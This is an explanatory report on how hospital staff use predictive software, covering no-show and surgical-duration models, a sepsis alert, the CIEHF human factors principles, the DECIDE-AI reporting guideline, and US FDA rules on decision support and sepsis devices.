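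The navigator was a trained staff member, fluent in English and Spanish, who asked patients what might stop them from coming and tried to solve the problem. Even so, the benefit was statistically significant only for English speakers, and not for Hispanic or Asian patients or those on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. None of the eight studies tested an offer of transport alone, and evidence on transport from other research is mixed, according to the review.

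Fewer missed appointments do not always mean that more patients see a doctor. In one of the telephone trials, the no-show rate was 22.8% with calls and 29.2% without, but the review concludes that the calls probably did not increase attendance. Some patients presumably cancelled when called, which frees the slot for someone else but still leaves the patient who cancelled without care.

It is also unclear how much the prediction adds, because no study in the review compared calling high-risk patients with calling everyone. *Optimizing number and timing of appointment reminders* (2018), a US trial of automated reminders, gives some support for targeting. Among high-risk patients, 20.5% missed their visit after two reminders and 24–25% after one. Among patients overall, 4.4% missed it after two and 5–6% after one. The second reminder therefore prevented several times as many missed visits per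 100 high-risk patients as per 100 patients overall.

The MetroHealth system in Cleveland tested live calls from schedulers to patients whose predicted risk of missing an appointment was at least 15%. Flagel reports that 33% of patients in the call group missed their appointment, compared with 36% of those receiving standard care. Among Black patients the figures were 36% and 42%, so the calls narrowed the racial gap. The model did not use race. Lead author Yasir Tarabichi told Ideastream Public Media (2023) that minority patients were more likely to answer the phone. Case Western Reserve University (2023) notes that access to technology varies widely across Cleveland, which may be why calls helped where text messages had not.

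Outreach can also be unfair if the model underestimates how often a group misses appointments. In the Texas study, Epic's model predicted about 14% fewer missed appointments among Black patients than occurred. A clinic that called only patients above a set risk score would have left out some Black patients who needed a call.

Flagel also describes a US academic health system that used its vendor's model to pilot outreach but rejected overbooking as unfair. Missed appointments fell by an average of 9% across 12 clinics, though the pilot had no control group.

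### Clerical staff at an English hospital trust

The best account of how schedulers use such a tool comes from a large NHS trust in England. Laverty, McCawley and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance*, followed nine outpatient services that volunteered to try a bought-in model in 2024. The software sorted patients into low, medium and high risk. Clerical staff were supposed to telephone them, starting with the high-risk group, and use a script to ask whether they needed anything, such as transport or an interpreter.

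In the first phase, services called between 3% and 39% of eligible patients. Missed appointments fell by a statistically significant amount at three of the nine services, all of which were also running other schemes to reduce them. In the second phase, missed appointments fell significantly at one of four services, from 20.4% to 19.1%.

The calls appear to have helped at one service. In the first phase, staff called 39% of patients, and missed appointments fell from 10.0% to 7.2%. In the second phase, they called only 8%, and the rate rose to 10.3%. But the second phase overlapped with the summer holidays, when more patients miss appointments anyway.

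The researchers' 30 periods of observation help explain the low number of calls. The trust had assumed that staff already rang patients and so would need no extra time. Some staff did, but other services gave the job to ward clerks or medical secretaries who rarely made such calls. One said they "hadn't signed up to work in a call centre" and called in sick the next day. Training was a one-hour drop-in session on the software. One person did not know which button to press when a patient didn't answer and kept notes on scrap paper instead. Many were unsure whom to call, when, or how often.

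Most staff did not use the script. Their calls were quick reminders, some as short as 20 seconds, with no offer of help. When a patient did ask for transport or an interpreter, staff and even managers often didn't know how to book it. Some clerks could not reschedule appointments and had to pass the request to another team. Patients complained that they had already confirmed by text, or had tried to cancel but got no response.

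The supplier had removed sex and ethnicity from the model to avoid bias, but some staff appeared to skip patients whose names were not obviously British, apparently because they found it difficult to talk by phone with people who spoke little English. Testing the model for bias would not have found this, because it arose in how staff worked through the list. Better access to interpreters would probably have helped these patients more than a more accurate score.

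The trust kept the software but let services choose whether to use it. It also changed the training and gave services a calculator for working out the staff time needed.

### Predicting how long an operation will take

Hospitals usually estimate how long an operation will take from the surgeon's guess or the average of similar past operations. Both tend to be inaccurate. At Duke University's hospitals, only 44% of schedulers' estimates in 2021 and early 2022 were within 20% of the actual time, and underestimates were 2.6 times as common as overestimates.

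The main randomised trial took place at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer centre, in spring 2018. Strömblad, Baxter-King and colleagues randomly assigned 683 bowel and gynaecological operations to have their length planned using either a machine-learning model or the usual process (*Effect of a predictive model on planned surgical duration accuracy*, *JAMA Surgery*, 2021).

| | Usual process | Model |
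|---|---|---|
| Average error in planned length | 59.3 minutes | 49.5 minutes |
| Average delay to the next patient's start | 49.4 minutes | 16.3 minutes |
| Time patients spent in the building before surgery | 173.3 minutes | 148.1 minutes |
| Gap between operations | 70.6 minutes | 69.1 minutes |

A 10-minute improvement in accuracy cut patients' waiting time by 33 minutes because the direction of an error matters as well as its size. If an operation takes 180 minutes, estimates of 150 and 210 are equally wrong, but the first makes the next patient wait half an hour, while the second leaves the theatre free early. *Machine learning tool may streamline OR scheduling*, in Physician's Weekly, quotes the researchers' finding that the model reduced the tendency to underestimate operating times. Longer estimates could have left surgeons idle, but the gap between operations did not grow. The trial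 did not report how patients felt about their care.

Duke's developers had to make the same trade-off explicitly. In *Development, deployment, and implementation of a machine learning surgical case length prediction*, Zaribafzadeh, Webster and colleagues (2023) trained the model with different weights for errors on short operations (30 minutes or less) and errors on longer ones. They chose the weights that best reduced both the overall error and the gap between overestimates and underestimates, which the health system wanted to balance. They were particularly concerned about short operations, since overestimating those reduces how many fit into a day. A setting like this affects whether patients wait or theatres stand empty, so managers should know about it and help choose it.

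Newer studies mostly test accuracy on past records. *Development and evaluation of an operative case length prediction model*, a 2026 study from the University of Pennsylvania, found that its model was off by an average of 39.6 minutes, compared with 51.8 minutes for the estimate built into the electronic record. The study did not test whether patients waited less. A second randomised trial, *A statistical model-driven surgical case scheduling system improves multiple measures*, compared a regression model with historical averages at a single centre and found that the model improved efficiency.

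More information does not necessarily improve people's estimates of operating time. In *Accuracy of operative time prediction in endometriosis surgery*, a randomised pilot study from 2026, estimates based on the fullest preoperative information were accurate about 20 percentage points less often than those based on a single piece of information, though this difference could be due to chance.

### Who could change the estimate

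At Memorial Sloan Kettering, the model made its estimates at 3 a.m. on the day before surgery. A scheduling manager then typed each one over the existing figure, according to the trial's registry record, which Syfrah (2018) reproduces. The record describes no step at which the manager or the surgeon could reject the model's figure. In the comparison group, the scheduling office could keep the default, use a time from the surgeon's notes or make its own estimate. The trial therefore compared the model with human judgement, and it provides little evidence of how well the two work together.

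From August 2022, Duke's booking software showed schedulers the model's estimate of operating time. Managers told schedulers to use the estimate but allowed them to change it. Across 33,815 operations, the schedulers' estimates moved closer to the model's month by month. The share of schedulers' estimates within 20% of the actual time was 3.4 percentage points higher than before the launch. Always using the model's figure would have raised that share by another 5.9 points, so the schedulers achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. Some of the gain may not have come from the model, because Duke also asked surgeons to record planned procedures more accurately.

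At three Baylor Scott & White hospitals in Texas, surgeons and schedulers often changed the time that Epic's software predicted. Elsaqa, El Tayeb and colleagues (2024) held an online meeting and sent emails urging surgeons to stop. Wolters Kluwer's *Intervention with surgeons improves the accuracy of predicted operating room time* (2024) reports the results for 8,821 operations:

| | Before | After |
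|---|---|---|
| Someone changed the predicted time | 19.8% | 7.6% |
| Scheduled time accurate | 41.7% | 47.9% |
| Operation ran longer than scheduled | 38.9% | 31.8% |
| Operation finished earlier than scheduled | 19.2% | 20.2% |

People's changes evidently made the estimates too short overall. But if making fewer changes explained the entire rise in accuracy, about half of the estimates that people stopped changing would have had to go from inaccurate to accurate. That seems high, and there was no comparison group, so other improvements may have contributed.

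Elsaqa and colleagues suggest two reasons why surgeons change the times. Some don't trust the software to allow for a complicated case. Others may enter a shorter time to fit an extra or urgent operation into a full list. Explaining the prediction or showing its uncertainty might help the first group, but it wouldn't change what the second group does, because they may already know the estimate is right. Adding an operation may mean that the last patient on the list goes home without one.

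Neither study shows that every change was a mistake. Duke's model did not use patients' other illnesses, for example, so a surgeon who expected a difficult operation could have had good reason to add an hour. A hospital that banned all changes could not use what surgeons know about their patients to correct the schedule.

### How scheduling differs from bedside tools

A nurse who doubts a sepsis alert can look at the patient, but a booking clerk who doubts a no-show score usually has only the same records as the software, unless the clerk phones the patient. Patients are even less able to object, because those in a crowded waiting room have no reason to suspect that two people were booked into the same slot because of a prediction.

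The harm is also easy to overlook. Twenty minutes of extra waiting would rarely lead to an incident report, and it may happen weeks after the booking, in front of a receptionist who did not make the booking. Samorani and colleagues found the 30% difference only by comparing groups across many appointments. Neither clerks nor patients see enough cases to notice such a pattern, so a clinic would have to measure waiting times by patient group routinely.

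In one respect, scheduling staff should find it easier than clinicians to develop calibrated trust. They can check who attended and when an operation ended, whereas nobody can be sure who had sepsis. This helps only if the results reach the person who relied on the prediction. When a high-risk patient attends after a reminder call, the clerk can't tell whether the call worked or the score was wrong.

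There is very little research on the people who use these tools. Laverty and colleagues describe their study, which covers one trust, as the first of its kind in a clinical setting. None of the eight studies in Oikonomidi and colleagues' review formally evaluated whether staff or patients found the intervention acceptable. In one of them, eight doctors and managers attended a debriefing; they thought the intervention had worked but raised problems with the extra workload. The surgery studies measured how often or how far people departed from the software's estimate, but not whether each change was an improvement.

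None of these studies gave schedulers deliberately wrong predictions, as researchers have done with doctors, so they don't measure automation bias in schedulers. Hospitals already record when operations start and finish. If they also saved the model's original estimate, any change to it, and who made the change and why, they could learn a good deal without an experiment.

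## The eight principles of the UK human factors white paper

Many of the hospitals described so far learned how staff would respond to their software only after installing it. In September 2021, the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF) published a white paper on what to consider beforehand, with human factors specialist Mark Sujan as lead author. University of York's *New white paper on human factors in healthcare AI published* (2021) traces it to a project Sujan led in a programme on the safety of autonomous systems.

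CIEHF wrote the paper for people who develop, regulate, buy or use healthcare AI, or fund research on it. CIEHF says it meant the paper to start a conversation, not to serve as a "how-to guide for practitioners". The eight principles therefore list things to consider, and a hospital has to set its own limits and order of priority.

### Why an accurate algorithm is not enough

Most evaluations compare software with clinicians on one narrow task. CIEHF argues that the real difficulties appear later, when the software becomes part of a clinic with its own staff, equipment and routines. Its best example is a Google Health system that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The system was about as accurate as specialists on past images, but that test could not have revealed the problems that arose when clinics in Thailand began using it. Poor lighting spoiled some of the photographs,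 and the software rejected images that human readers could have assessed. Staff retook photographs several times while patients waited, and some patients got unnecessary referrals because the software could not read their images. Slow internet connections caused backlogs.

A second example is an infusion pump that sets the dose automatically. A second nurse often checks the first nurse's pump settings, and the two use the check for teaching and discussion, which may be lost if the pump makes the check unnecessary. The pump also accounts only for recorded drugs, so it might set a dangerous rate after a doctor gives an injection without documenting it. CIEHF advises designers to study what staff actually do ("work-as-done") rather than the procedure on paper ("work-as-imagined").

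These examples show that accuracy is not enough, but not that following the eight principles leads to better care. Much of the supporting evidence comes from other industries, such as the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television programme on a phone. Sujan, Pool and Salmon (2022), in *Eight human factors and ergonomics principles for healthcare artificial intelligence*, acknowledge that there had been few human factors studies of healthcare AI. The white paper also suggests that AI could help emergency call handlers recognise cardiac arrests, and mentions only in an endnote that the Copenhagen trial found no significant improvement.

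### What the principles ask for

The first principle is that AI should support situation awareness. Designers should work out what each member of staff needs to know, and what the software should tell them in normal operation and in an emergency. They also have to consider the other devices that the same nurse must attend to. CIEHF extends the idea to patients, who need to understand enough to ask questions and give informed consent.

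Under the workload principle, a hospital should check whether the software saves work, and for whom. CIEHF cites a study of a US emergency department where physicians spent about 40% of their time entering data and less than 30% on direct patient care. The researchers estimated that a busy ten-hour shift could involve 4,000 mouse clicks. Too little work is also a risk, because people's attention drifts.

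To guard against automation bias, CIEHF recommends software that explains its outputs and training in what the software gets wrong. It also warns that an algorithm's accuracy alone does not predict what will happen when a clinician sees a wrong output.

CIEHF's principle on explanation and trust is that users should be able to question the software, for example by asking why it did not choose another diagnosis or by changing a value to see whether the output changes. CIEHF also points out that models find correlations, while people tend to read an explanation as a statement about causes.

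Human–AI teaming borrows from a theory of human teams, in which good colleagues monitor one another's work, back one another up and adapt. CIEHF asks designers to let staff see what the software is doing and whether it is working properly. It also imagines software that detects when people are overloaded and takes over some of their tasks. Human–AI teaming seems the most speculative of the eight principles.

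Training should give staff a basic understanding of how the tool works and regular practice in the skills it takes over, for example in simulations. CIEHF adds that training is no substitute for good design.

The principle on relationships concerns what else happens during a task. A nurse who adjusts an infusion also talks to the patient and notices discomfort. If a machine adjusts it, the hospital should check whether the nurse spends the time saved with patients or is given other work.

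The last principle covers ethical issues, including fairness, privacy, autonomy and responsibility for decisions. As originally worded, it is only a statement that AI raises such challenges, so it gives developers no requirement to meet. In *Considering human-machine interaction*, Sujan rewords it as a requirement that AI be "robust and ethical", with a focus on autonomy, safety, privacy, transparency and reducing bias. This version still does not specify how much bias is acceptable.

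### Three methods, tried on an invented alert

Suppose a hospital plans to introduce a sepsis alert on a 28-bed ward. The software recalculates each patient's risk score every hour. When the score passes a threshold, the patient's nurse gets a phone message listing the three measurements that raised it most. The nurse examines the patient and decides whether to call the doctor.

The hospital could start with a task analysis. This method has more than 100 versions, but in all of them the analyst collects information about the work, organizes it in a usable form such as a diagram, and looks for problems. On this ward, the steps might be measuring vital signs, entering them, noticing a change, calling the doctor, getting an order and giving the drug. For each step, the analyst records who does it, what they need to know and what can delay them. The analyst might find that nurses write the six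 o'clock measurements on paper and enter them at seven. Even with a good model, the alert would then be an hour late.

The situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT) measures what people know in the middle of a task. A nurse works through a simulated shift, and the researchers freeze it at moments the nurse can't predict. They hide the screens and ask questions at three levels:

- perception: which of your patients has the fastest pulse?
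- comprehension: why might the patient in bed 4 be confused?
- projection: who is most likely to need a doctor in the next hour?

They then compare the answers with what was happening in the simulation. Running the same shift with and without the alert would show whether nurses learn less about patients the software has not flagged.

SAGAT depends heavily on memory. A nurse who has forgotten a pulse rate but knows where to find it would score badly, even though they might still work safely. The method also fits awkwardly with CIEHF's emphasis on whole systems. CIEHF describes a newer theory in which awareness is spread across staff and equipment, and questioning a single nurse can't measure that.

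For workload, the best-known method is the NASA Task Load Index. After a task, people rate six aspects of it, usually from 0 to 100, with higher numbers meaning a heavier load or a worse result. The simplest version takes the average:

Workload = (mental demand + physical demand + time pressure + poor performance + effort + frustration) / 6

Suppose nurses try two designs of the alert and give these average ratings:

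| | Phone message | Icon on the ward screen |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 60 | 60 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 20 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 40 |
| Poor performance | 30 | 30 |
| Effort | 55 | 50 |
| Frustration | 65 | 40 |
| Workload | 50 | 40 |

The icon has a lower workload score than the phone message. The separate ratings suggest that this is because the message hurries and annoys people, as the clinical thinking is equally hard with both designs. But a lower score is not always better, because nurses who rarely notice the icon would also report little workload.

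Because these ratings are subjective, the hospital should also time the work. At Michigan, 13% of the patients flagged by the second Epic model had sepsis. If checking each flagged patient takes eight minutes, nurses with that model would spend about an hour (8 / 0.13 ≈ 62 minutes) on checks for each true case flagged.

### Eight requirements the alert could fail

Writing each principle as a requirement that the ward alert could fail makes the principle testable. The limits in this table are only examples.

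| Principle | Requirement | Method of test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Nurses know as much about unflagged patients as they did before | SAGAT in a simulated shift, with and without the alert | Nurses with the alert know who is flagged but miss a rising pulse in someone else |
| Workload | Alerts take at most 20 minutes of a nurse's shift | Timing on the ward, plus the NASA index | Medicine rounds run late on shifts with many alerts |
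| Automation bias | Nurses still call the doctor about a sick patient the software has missed | Simulation with one missed case and one false alert | Nurses with the alert call later than nurses without it |
| Explanation and trust | The three measurements help nurses tell right alerts from wrong ones | Same cases with and without the measurements, half the alerts wrong | Nurses like the measurements but follow just as many wrong alerts |
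| Human–AI teaming | Nurses know within 15 minutes when the software has stopped receiving data | Cut off the laboratory results in a simulation | Nurses treat an old score as current |
| Training | All staff, including temporary staff, can name the patients for whom the alert is unreliable | Short case test at the start and after six months; practice with the alert switched off | Scores fall, or temporary nurses have had no training |
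| Relationships | Nurses spend as much time with patients as before | Observation before and after the launch; interviews with patients | Nurses visit unflagged patients less often |
| Ethics | The alert finds sepsis equally well in all patient groups, and staff respond equally fast | Regular audit of missed cases and response times by group | One group has more missed cases or longer waits |

Some of these requirements conflict. Adding more vital signs to the message might improve awareness, but the message would take longer to read. CIEHF gives no rule for such choices, so the hospital has to decide which failure would be worse on that ward.

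One ward also has too few patients for some of the tests. Suppose an audit covers 40 septic patients from a minority ethnic group, and the alert found 24 of them, or 60%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 75%, so a gap of ten percentage points between groups could easily go unnoticed. The hospital would have to combine data from many wards or several years.

Nurses in a simulation also know that someone is watching them. *Examining human-AI interaction in real-world healthcare beyond the laboratory* criticises established usability methods for medical devices because they concentrate on laboratory settings. The ward should therefore repeat whichever tests are feasible after launch, when the alert has become routine.

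### The hope placed in explanations

CIEHF recommends explanation as a remedy for automation bias in two of its eight principles. Later experiments give this little support. The heatmaps in the Jabbour trial, for example, did little to protect clinicians from a biased model.

These experiments tested fixed explanations, which CIEHF had already called inadequate. They are stronger evidence against the explanations developers usually build than against the dialogue CIEHF proposed, which remains largely untested as a protection against wrong advice. The dialogue may not work on a ward, because clinicians who used TREWS had little time to explore even its starred measurements, and a nurse who gets several false alerts a shift is unlikely to question each one. A language model could make the conversation easier, but it might give plausible reasons that have nothing to do with how the sepsis score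 was calculated.

The principle also asks explanations both to support trust and to reduce over-reliance, and these aims can conflict. When the output is wrong, a convincing explanation can increase both trust and over-reliance. Warning users that a particular answer is doubtful avoids this conflict, and it helped physicians in the one randomised trial described earlier.

The evidence on training is inconclusive, because the trial of trained physicians in Pakistan had no untrained group. CIEHF's advice to measure workload and study how staff actually work has better support. At the English trust that asked clerks to telephone patients, a few days of observation beforehand would probably have shown that the calls needed extra staff time.

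### What DECIDE-AI asks early trials to report

Hospitals can learn from one another's trials only if researchers describe the people who used the software. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) published a checklist for this purpose, DECIDE-AI, in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. It applies to the first small studies in which software influences the care of real patients. They consulted 151 experts, including Sujan, from 18 countries. The final checklist has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones.

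DECIDE-AI treats users as participants in the study, alongside the patients, because a user's experience can change how well the tool works. Researchers should report:

- how they recruited the users, and the users' characteristics
- what training the users had
- who made the final decision, and how
- how often people used the tool, and whether they used it as intended
- how often they agreed with it, why they departed from it, and whether it changed their minds
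- errors by the software or its users, and any harm to patients
- how usable the tool was by a recognised standard, and how users' performance changed with practice

The experts considered including users' trust and the interpretability of the output, two of CIEHF's central concerns, but left both out. Vasey and colleagues explain that there is no accepted way to measure either in clinical AI. Some of the experts also argued that an output's clinical value may not depend on whether users can interpret it. Leaving both out is reasonable for a list of minimum standards. The item on agreement comes closest to covering trust, but a study can follow DECIDE-AI in full without reporting whether staff trusted the tool too much.

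DECIDE-AI also governs only what researchers report. If they did not study how users improved with practice, they can comply by saying so and giving the reason.

### How far studies comply

In *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, Gupta, Pearce and colleagues (2025) found six studies that tested such tools against a control group in real care. The studies reported a median of 3.5 of the 17 AI items. Only one described the software's users, and two assessed usability and how often users agreed with the software. None reported whether the software or its users made errors.

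In one of the six, only a quarter of the intensive care physicians said they used the tool regularly, and another quarter seldom used it. Without such figures, readers can't tell whether a disappointing result came from a poor model or from low use.

*AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) scored 19 studies of software for diagnosing glaucoma, an eye disease. On average, the studies covered 85% of the general reporting items but only 30% of the AI-specific ones. None reported user training, human factors methods, usability or learning curves.

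The glaucoma result probably makes researchers look more careless than they were. Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues counted a study as an early clinical evaluation if its patients had given informed consent. One of the 19 studies compared several machine-learning methods for diagnosing glaucoma from eye scans, and a study like that may have no users to describe. The respiratory studies are better evidence because people used all six tools in practice.

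Neither review can show whether DECIDE-AI has improved reporting. About half of the glaucoma studies were published before the guideline, and the rest were published within 13 months after it. All six respiratory studies had begun collecting data by 2020.

### Later guidance

In their 2022 article, Sujan and colleagues restated the eight principles and made some of them more specific. Hospitals should set aside time for staff training during working hours. Developers should also design a structured handover for when the software reaches its limits, like the fixed order in which some clinicians report a patient's age, injuries, signs and treatment to the next team. On the invented ward, the message might be: "No laboratory results since 2 a.m.; score unreliable; last blood pressure 95/60."

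The article also deals with blame. Software can log everything it does, and staff need to know how investigators would use those logs after an incident. If clinicians have to prove that an error was not their fault, they may be less willing to accept the software. Triage nurses had the same worry about records of their overrides.

A British standard, BS 30440, followed in 2023. *Validation framework for the use of AI in healthcare* (Sujan, Smith-Frazer et al., 2023) describes its 18 criteria, which cover a product's life from the first idea to monitoring in use. Human factors are part of every phase. An external auditor checks the developer's evidence, and hospitals can make certification a condition of purchase, as BSI's *Validation framework for the use of artificial intelligence (AI) within healthcare* (2023) suggests. The standard also covers software that medical device rules don't,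 including tools for planning resources, so it could apply to some scheduling software.

BS 30440 assumes that the supplier knows how the model was designed. A company that builds a product on someone else's language model may not know this, and would fail certification unless it could add its own safeguards around the model. Certification also doesn't show whether a hospital's nurses enter vital signs on time, so someone still has to check that on the ward.

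More recent guidance gives clinicians a larger part in such checks. *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch* (Habli, Sujan and Lawton, 2024) argues that clinicians should judge whether an AI-supported task suits their setting. CIEHF has produced a follow-up guide with questions for professionals to ask before they adopt AI, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Clinicians' guide to AI*. Clinicians are well placed to notice problems such as six o'clock measurements reaching the computer at seven. To influence the purchase, they would need time to investigate before the hospital signs a contract, and managers willing to delay it.

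## What regulators require of the human side

Suppliers must follow medical device law, but they can legally ignore CIEHF's principles, which are advice. The EU's AI Act will add legal duties for both suppliers and hospitals. Regulators also publish guidance on how they interpret the law. A supplier may depart from this guidance, but must then persuade the regulator that its own approach meets the legal requirement.

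### When US law leaves software alone

The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some decision support from the legal definition of a device. The agency's current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains the test. To escape regulation, software must meet all four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
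- It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about it.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

With the independent-review condition, Congress in effect let a clinician's ability to check the advice replace regulatory review of the software.

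To meet this condition, FDA recommends that suppliers explain in plain language who should use the software, what data it needs, how the developers built and tested it, and on which patients. For each patient, the screen should show the facts behind the software's recommendation and point out missing or corrupted data.

FDA gives an example of software that fails because doctors get too little information to review its suggestions. The software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The doctors have enough time and training, but the supplier does not tell them which information the software took from the record, what mix of patients it learned from or which factors mattered most.

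The test covers what the supplier intends and provides, not whether clinicians actually review anything. The intensive care doctors in the eye-tracking study had four explanations on the screen and looked at them only slightly more when the advice was dangerous. A tool could therefore pass the test and still get little independent review. FDA says some developers may need usability testing to show that their software meets the condition, but at a March 2026 town hall (FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026)) officials had no specific recommendations for such testing.

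### The 2022 guidance and automation bias

In its previous guidance, from September 2022, FDA interpreted the conditions in light of automation bias. In a webinar the next month, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), FDA officials explained that people are more likely to accept an output uncritically if the software gives a single answer instead of a list of options. They said urgency has a similar effect, because the clinician has no time to consider other information.

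The FDA therefore decided that software did more than support a decision if it gave one specific diagnosis or treatment, or if it was meant for time-critical decisions. Risk scores for a particular disease were also subject to regulation, although officials said at the webinar that a separate policy spared simple calculations in routine clinical use. Software for time-critical decisions also failed the independent-review condition.

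The FDA guidance mattered for sepsis tools because suppliers could argue that their tools predicted sepsis without diagnosing it. Silcox, a health policy researcher, told MedTech Dive that people had been unsure how FDA would treat such predictions until the guidance classed them as devices. At the time, neither Epic's sepsis tool nor the one from its competitor Cerner had FDA clearance.

Mark Sendak, a developer of Sepsis Watch, asked at the webinar how many hours or days would make a decision time-critical. He pointed out that a developer could lengthen the prediction window until clinicians had time to reach their own view. Brendan O'Leary of the FDA replied that the cut-off depends on the condition and the setting, and advised developers who wanted to avoid regulation to offer recommendations instead of alarms.

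*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, reports that some critics argued FDA had added conditions Congress never wrote. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, objects that FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper, and that doctors routinely make urgent decisions.

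The complaint about the citation is fair, but FDA could have cited much better evidence. In both the Jabbour trial and the mammography experiment, clinicians followed wrong output. There is weaker support for FDA's more specific claims that clinicians are more likely to do this when software gives a single answer instead of a list, and when time is short. In Spitzer's study, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses more often from a list than from a single answer. In Rosbach's study, time pressure did not make pathologists follow wrong advice more often.

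### What changed in January 2026

FDA issued a revised version on 6 January 2026 and a corrected one on 29 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls it unusual for the agency to make such changes without asking for public comment. The four conditions are the same, because only Congress can change them.

The main change is that FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three conditions. The software is still legally a device, and FDA could reverse this policy without new legislation.

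The same policy covers software that gives a single risk score. One of FDA's examples estimates the risk of future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. FDA would still regulate the same software if it predicted a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, because the doctor would have too little time to review the basis for the prediction. Officials added at the town hall that not every 24-hour prediction fails for this reason.

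FDA also moved its discussion of urgency and automation bias to the independent-review condition, and dropped the claim that single answers make automation bias more likely. Even after the move, software for urgent decisions still fails one of the four conditions and so remains a device.

Suppliers may now also explain less. In 2022, FDA recommended a summary of the software's logic or methods, but a summary of the general approach is now enough, at a level of detail that suits the user. FDA advises putting the most relevant information first to avoid overloading the reader. This is probably an improvement for busy clinicians, provided buyers can still get the details.

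The two versions treat sepsis and scheduling software as follows:

| Software | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alarm | Device | Device |
| Sepsis risk score without an alarm | Device | Probably a device, but a supplier has more room to argue |
| Appointment scheduler | Not a device | Not a device |

Both versions of FDA's guidance list the sepsis alarm as an example of a device. A sepsis score without an alarm is harder to classify. FDA may now tolerate a single score, but a prediction of sepsis within a few hours still leaves little time for review. Frequent measurements can also count as a pattern, in which case the software fails the first condition. FDA treats hourly pulse and oxygen readings as a pattern, but generally not routine vital signs from separate examinations.

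A supplier might try to escape regulation by offering a daily list of patients at raised risk of sepsis over the next several days, since the legal test favours warnings that leave doctors time to review them. But such early warnings are harder for clinicians to verify, because there may be nothing yet to find at the bedside. This problem led the TREWS developers to delay their alerts.

The same reasoning applies to treatment advice. FDA will not enforce the rules against software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, if the other conditions hold. Advice on vasopressor doses for a patient in septic shock would almost certainly be too urgent to qualify. Officials also said software built on a large language model can qualify if it lets the clinician review the basis for its recommendations.

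Scheduling software does not have to meet the four conditions, because the Cures Act has a separate exclusion for software that gives administrative support to a healthcare facility, and the statute mentions appointment schedules. FDA therefore does not assess whether a booking clerk can review a no-show score. A schedule that makes Black patients wait 30% longer also falls outside device law, though laws against discrimination may still apply. Software that ordered a surgical waiting list by how soon each patient might deteriorate would be harder to classify as administrative support.

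### Binding rules for sepsis software

Software that counts as a sepsis device has to meet rules written for this type of product. They date from April 2024, when FDA (2024) authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore and created a new category, 21 CFR 880.6316, for software that helps predict or diagnose sepsis. The category is in class II, the middle of three risk classes. Its "special controls" are binding, unlike guidance. FDA matched them to four risks:

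| Risk | Controls |
|---|---|
| The software puts a patient in the wrong risk category | Performance tests, software checks, labelling, monitoring after sale |
| It is biased or works poorly on new patients | Clinical tests, labelling, monitoring after sale |
| Users rely on it too much or misread it | Human factors assessment, labelling, information shown with the output |
| Data are missing or poor | Performance tests, software checks, labelling, monitoring after sale |

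The human factors assessment must show that the intended users can use the device safely and correctly, and interpret its results, in the place where they will work. The screen must show the information needed to interpret the output. The labelling has to cover:

- the patients in the development and test data, and how the researchers decided who had sepsis
- the test results, including groups of patients for whom the software may work less well
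- the inputs and outputs, and how to interpret them
- situations in which the software may perform below expectations
- a statement that nobody should use the output as the sole basis for judging whether a patient has sepsis
- a statement that the software is not for monitoring the response to treatment

After the sale, the supplier must check how well the software performs in real use, look for the causes of any change, and tell users how well it currently performs. This information could help staff calibrate their trust, since an average from their own hospital is more useful than one from a study elsewhere.

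The controls have gaps on the human side. FDA did not include monitoring after sale among the measures against over-reliance, so a supplier can meet the controls without checking whether staff have come to depend on the software. FDA also did not list ignored alerts or alert fatigue among the risks. The controls require suppliers to report accuracy but do not set a minimum PPV or a maximum number of alerts.

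Sepsis ImmunoScore avoids most of the alert problem because it works like a laboratory test. According to Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, a copy of FDA's decision summary, a clinician orders the score once for a patient with suspected sepsis. The software uses up to 22 measurements and needs at least 12 of them. If any of those 12 are missing after three and a half hours, the screen shows "No Result".

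Otherwise it shows a score from 0 to 100 and one of four risk categories. Below these it lists the measurements that raised the risk, those that lowered it and those that were unavailable. The labelling warns that a score of 20, which falls in the category "sepsis possible", does not mean a 20% chance of sepsis. The warning is necessary because many people would read the number that way.

Bayesian Health's version of TREWS has to meet the same controls, although it monitors patients continuously and so can produce many more false alarms.

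### How suppliers test usability

The special controls require a human factors assessment but do not describe how to do one. Suppliers usually follow FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors and usability engineering, and IEC 62366-1, an international standard published in 2015 and amended in 2020. Neither is legally binding, but FDA recognises the standard, and a supplier that skipped this kind of work would struggle to show that it had met the special controls, which are binding.

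The supplier first describes the users, their surroundings and the steps they take with the software, then works out how a user could go wrong at each step and what harm could follow. The FDA calls a task critical if doing it wrongly, or failing to do it, could cause serious harm, including harm from compromised care. This definition leaves out how likely the error is, because that is hard to estimate before people use the product. IEC 62366-1 uses a similar concept, the hazard-related use scenario, and links it to the supplier's general risk analysis.

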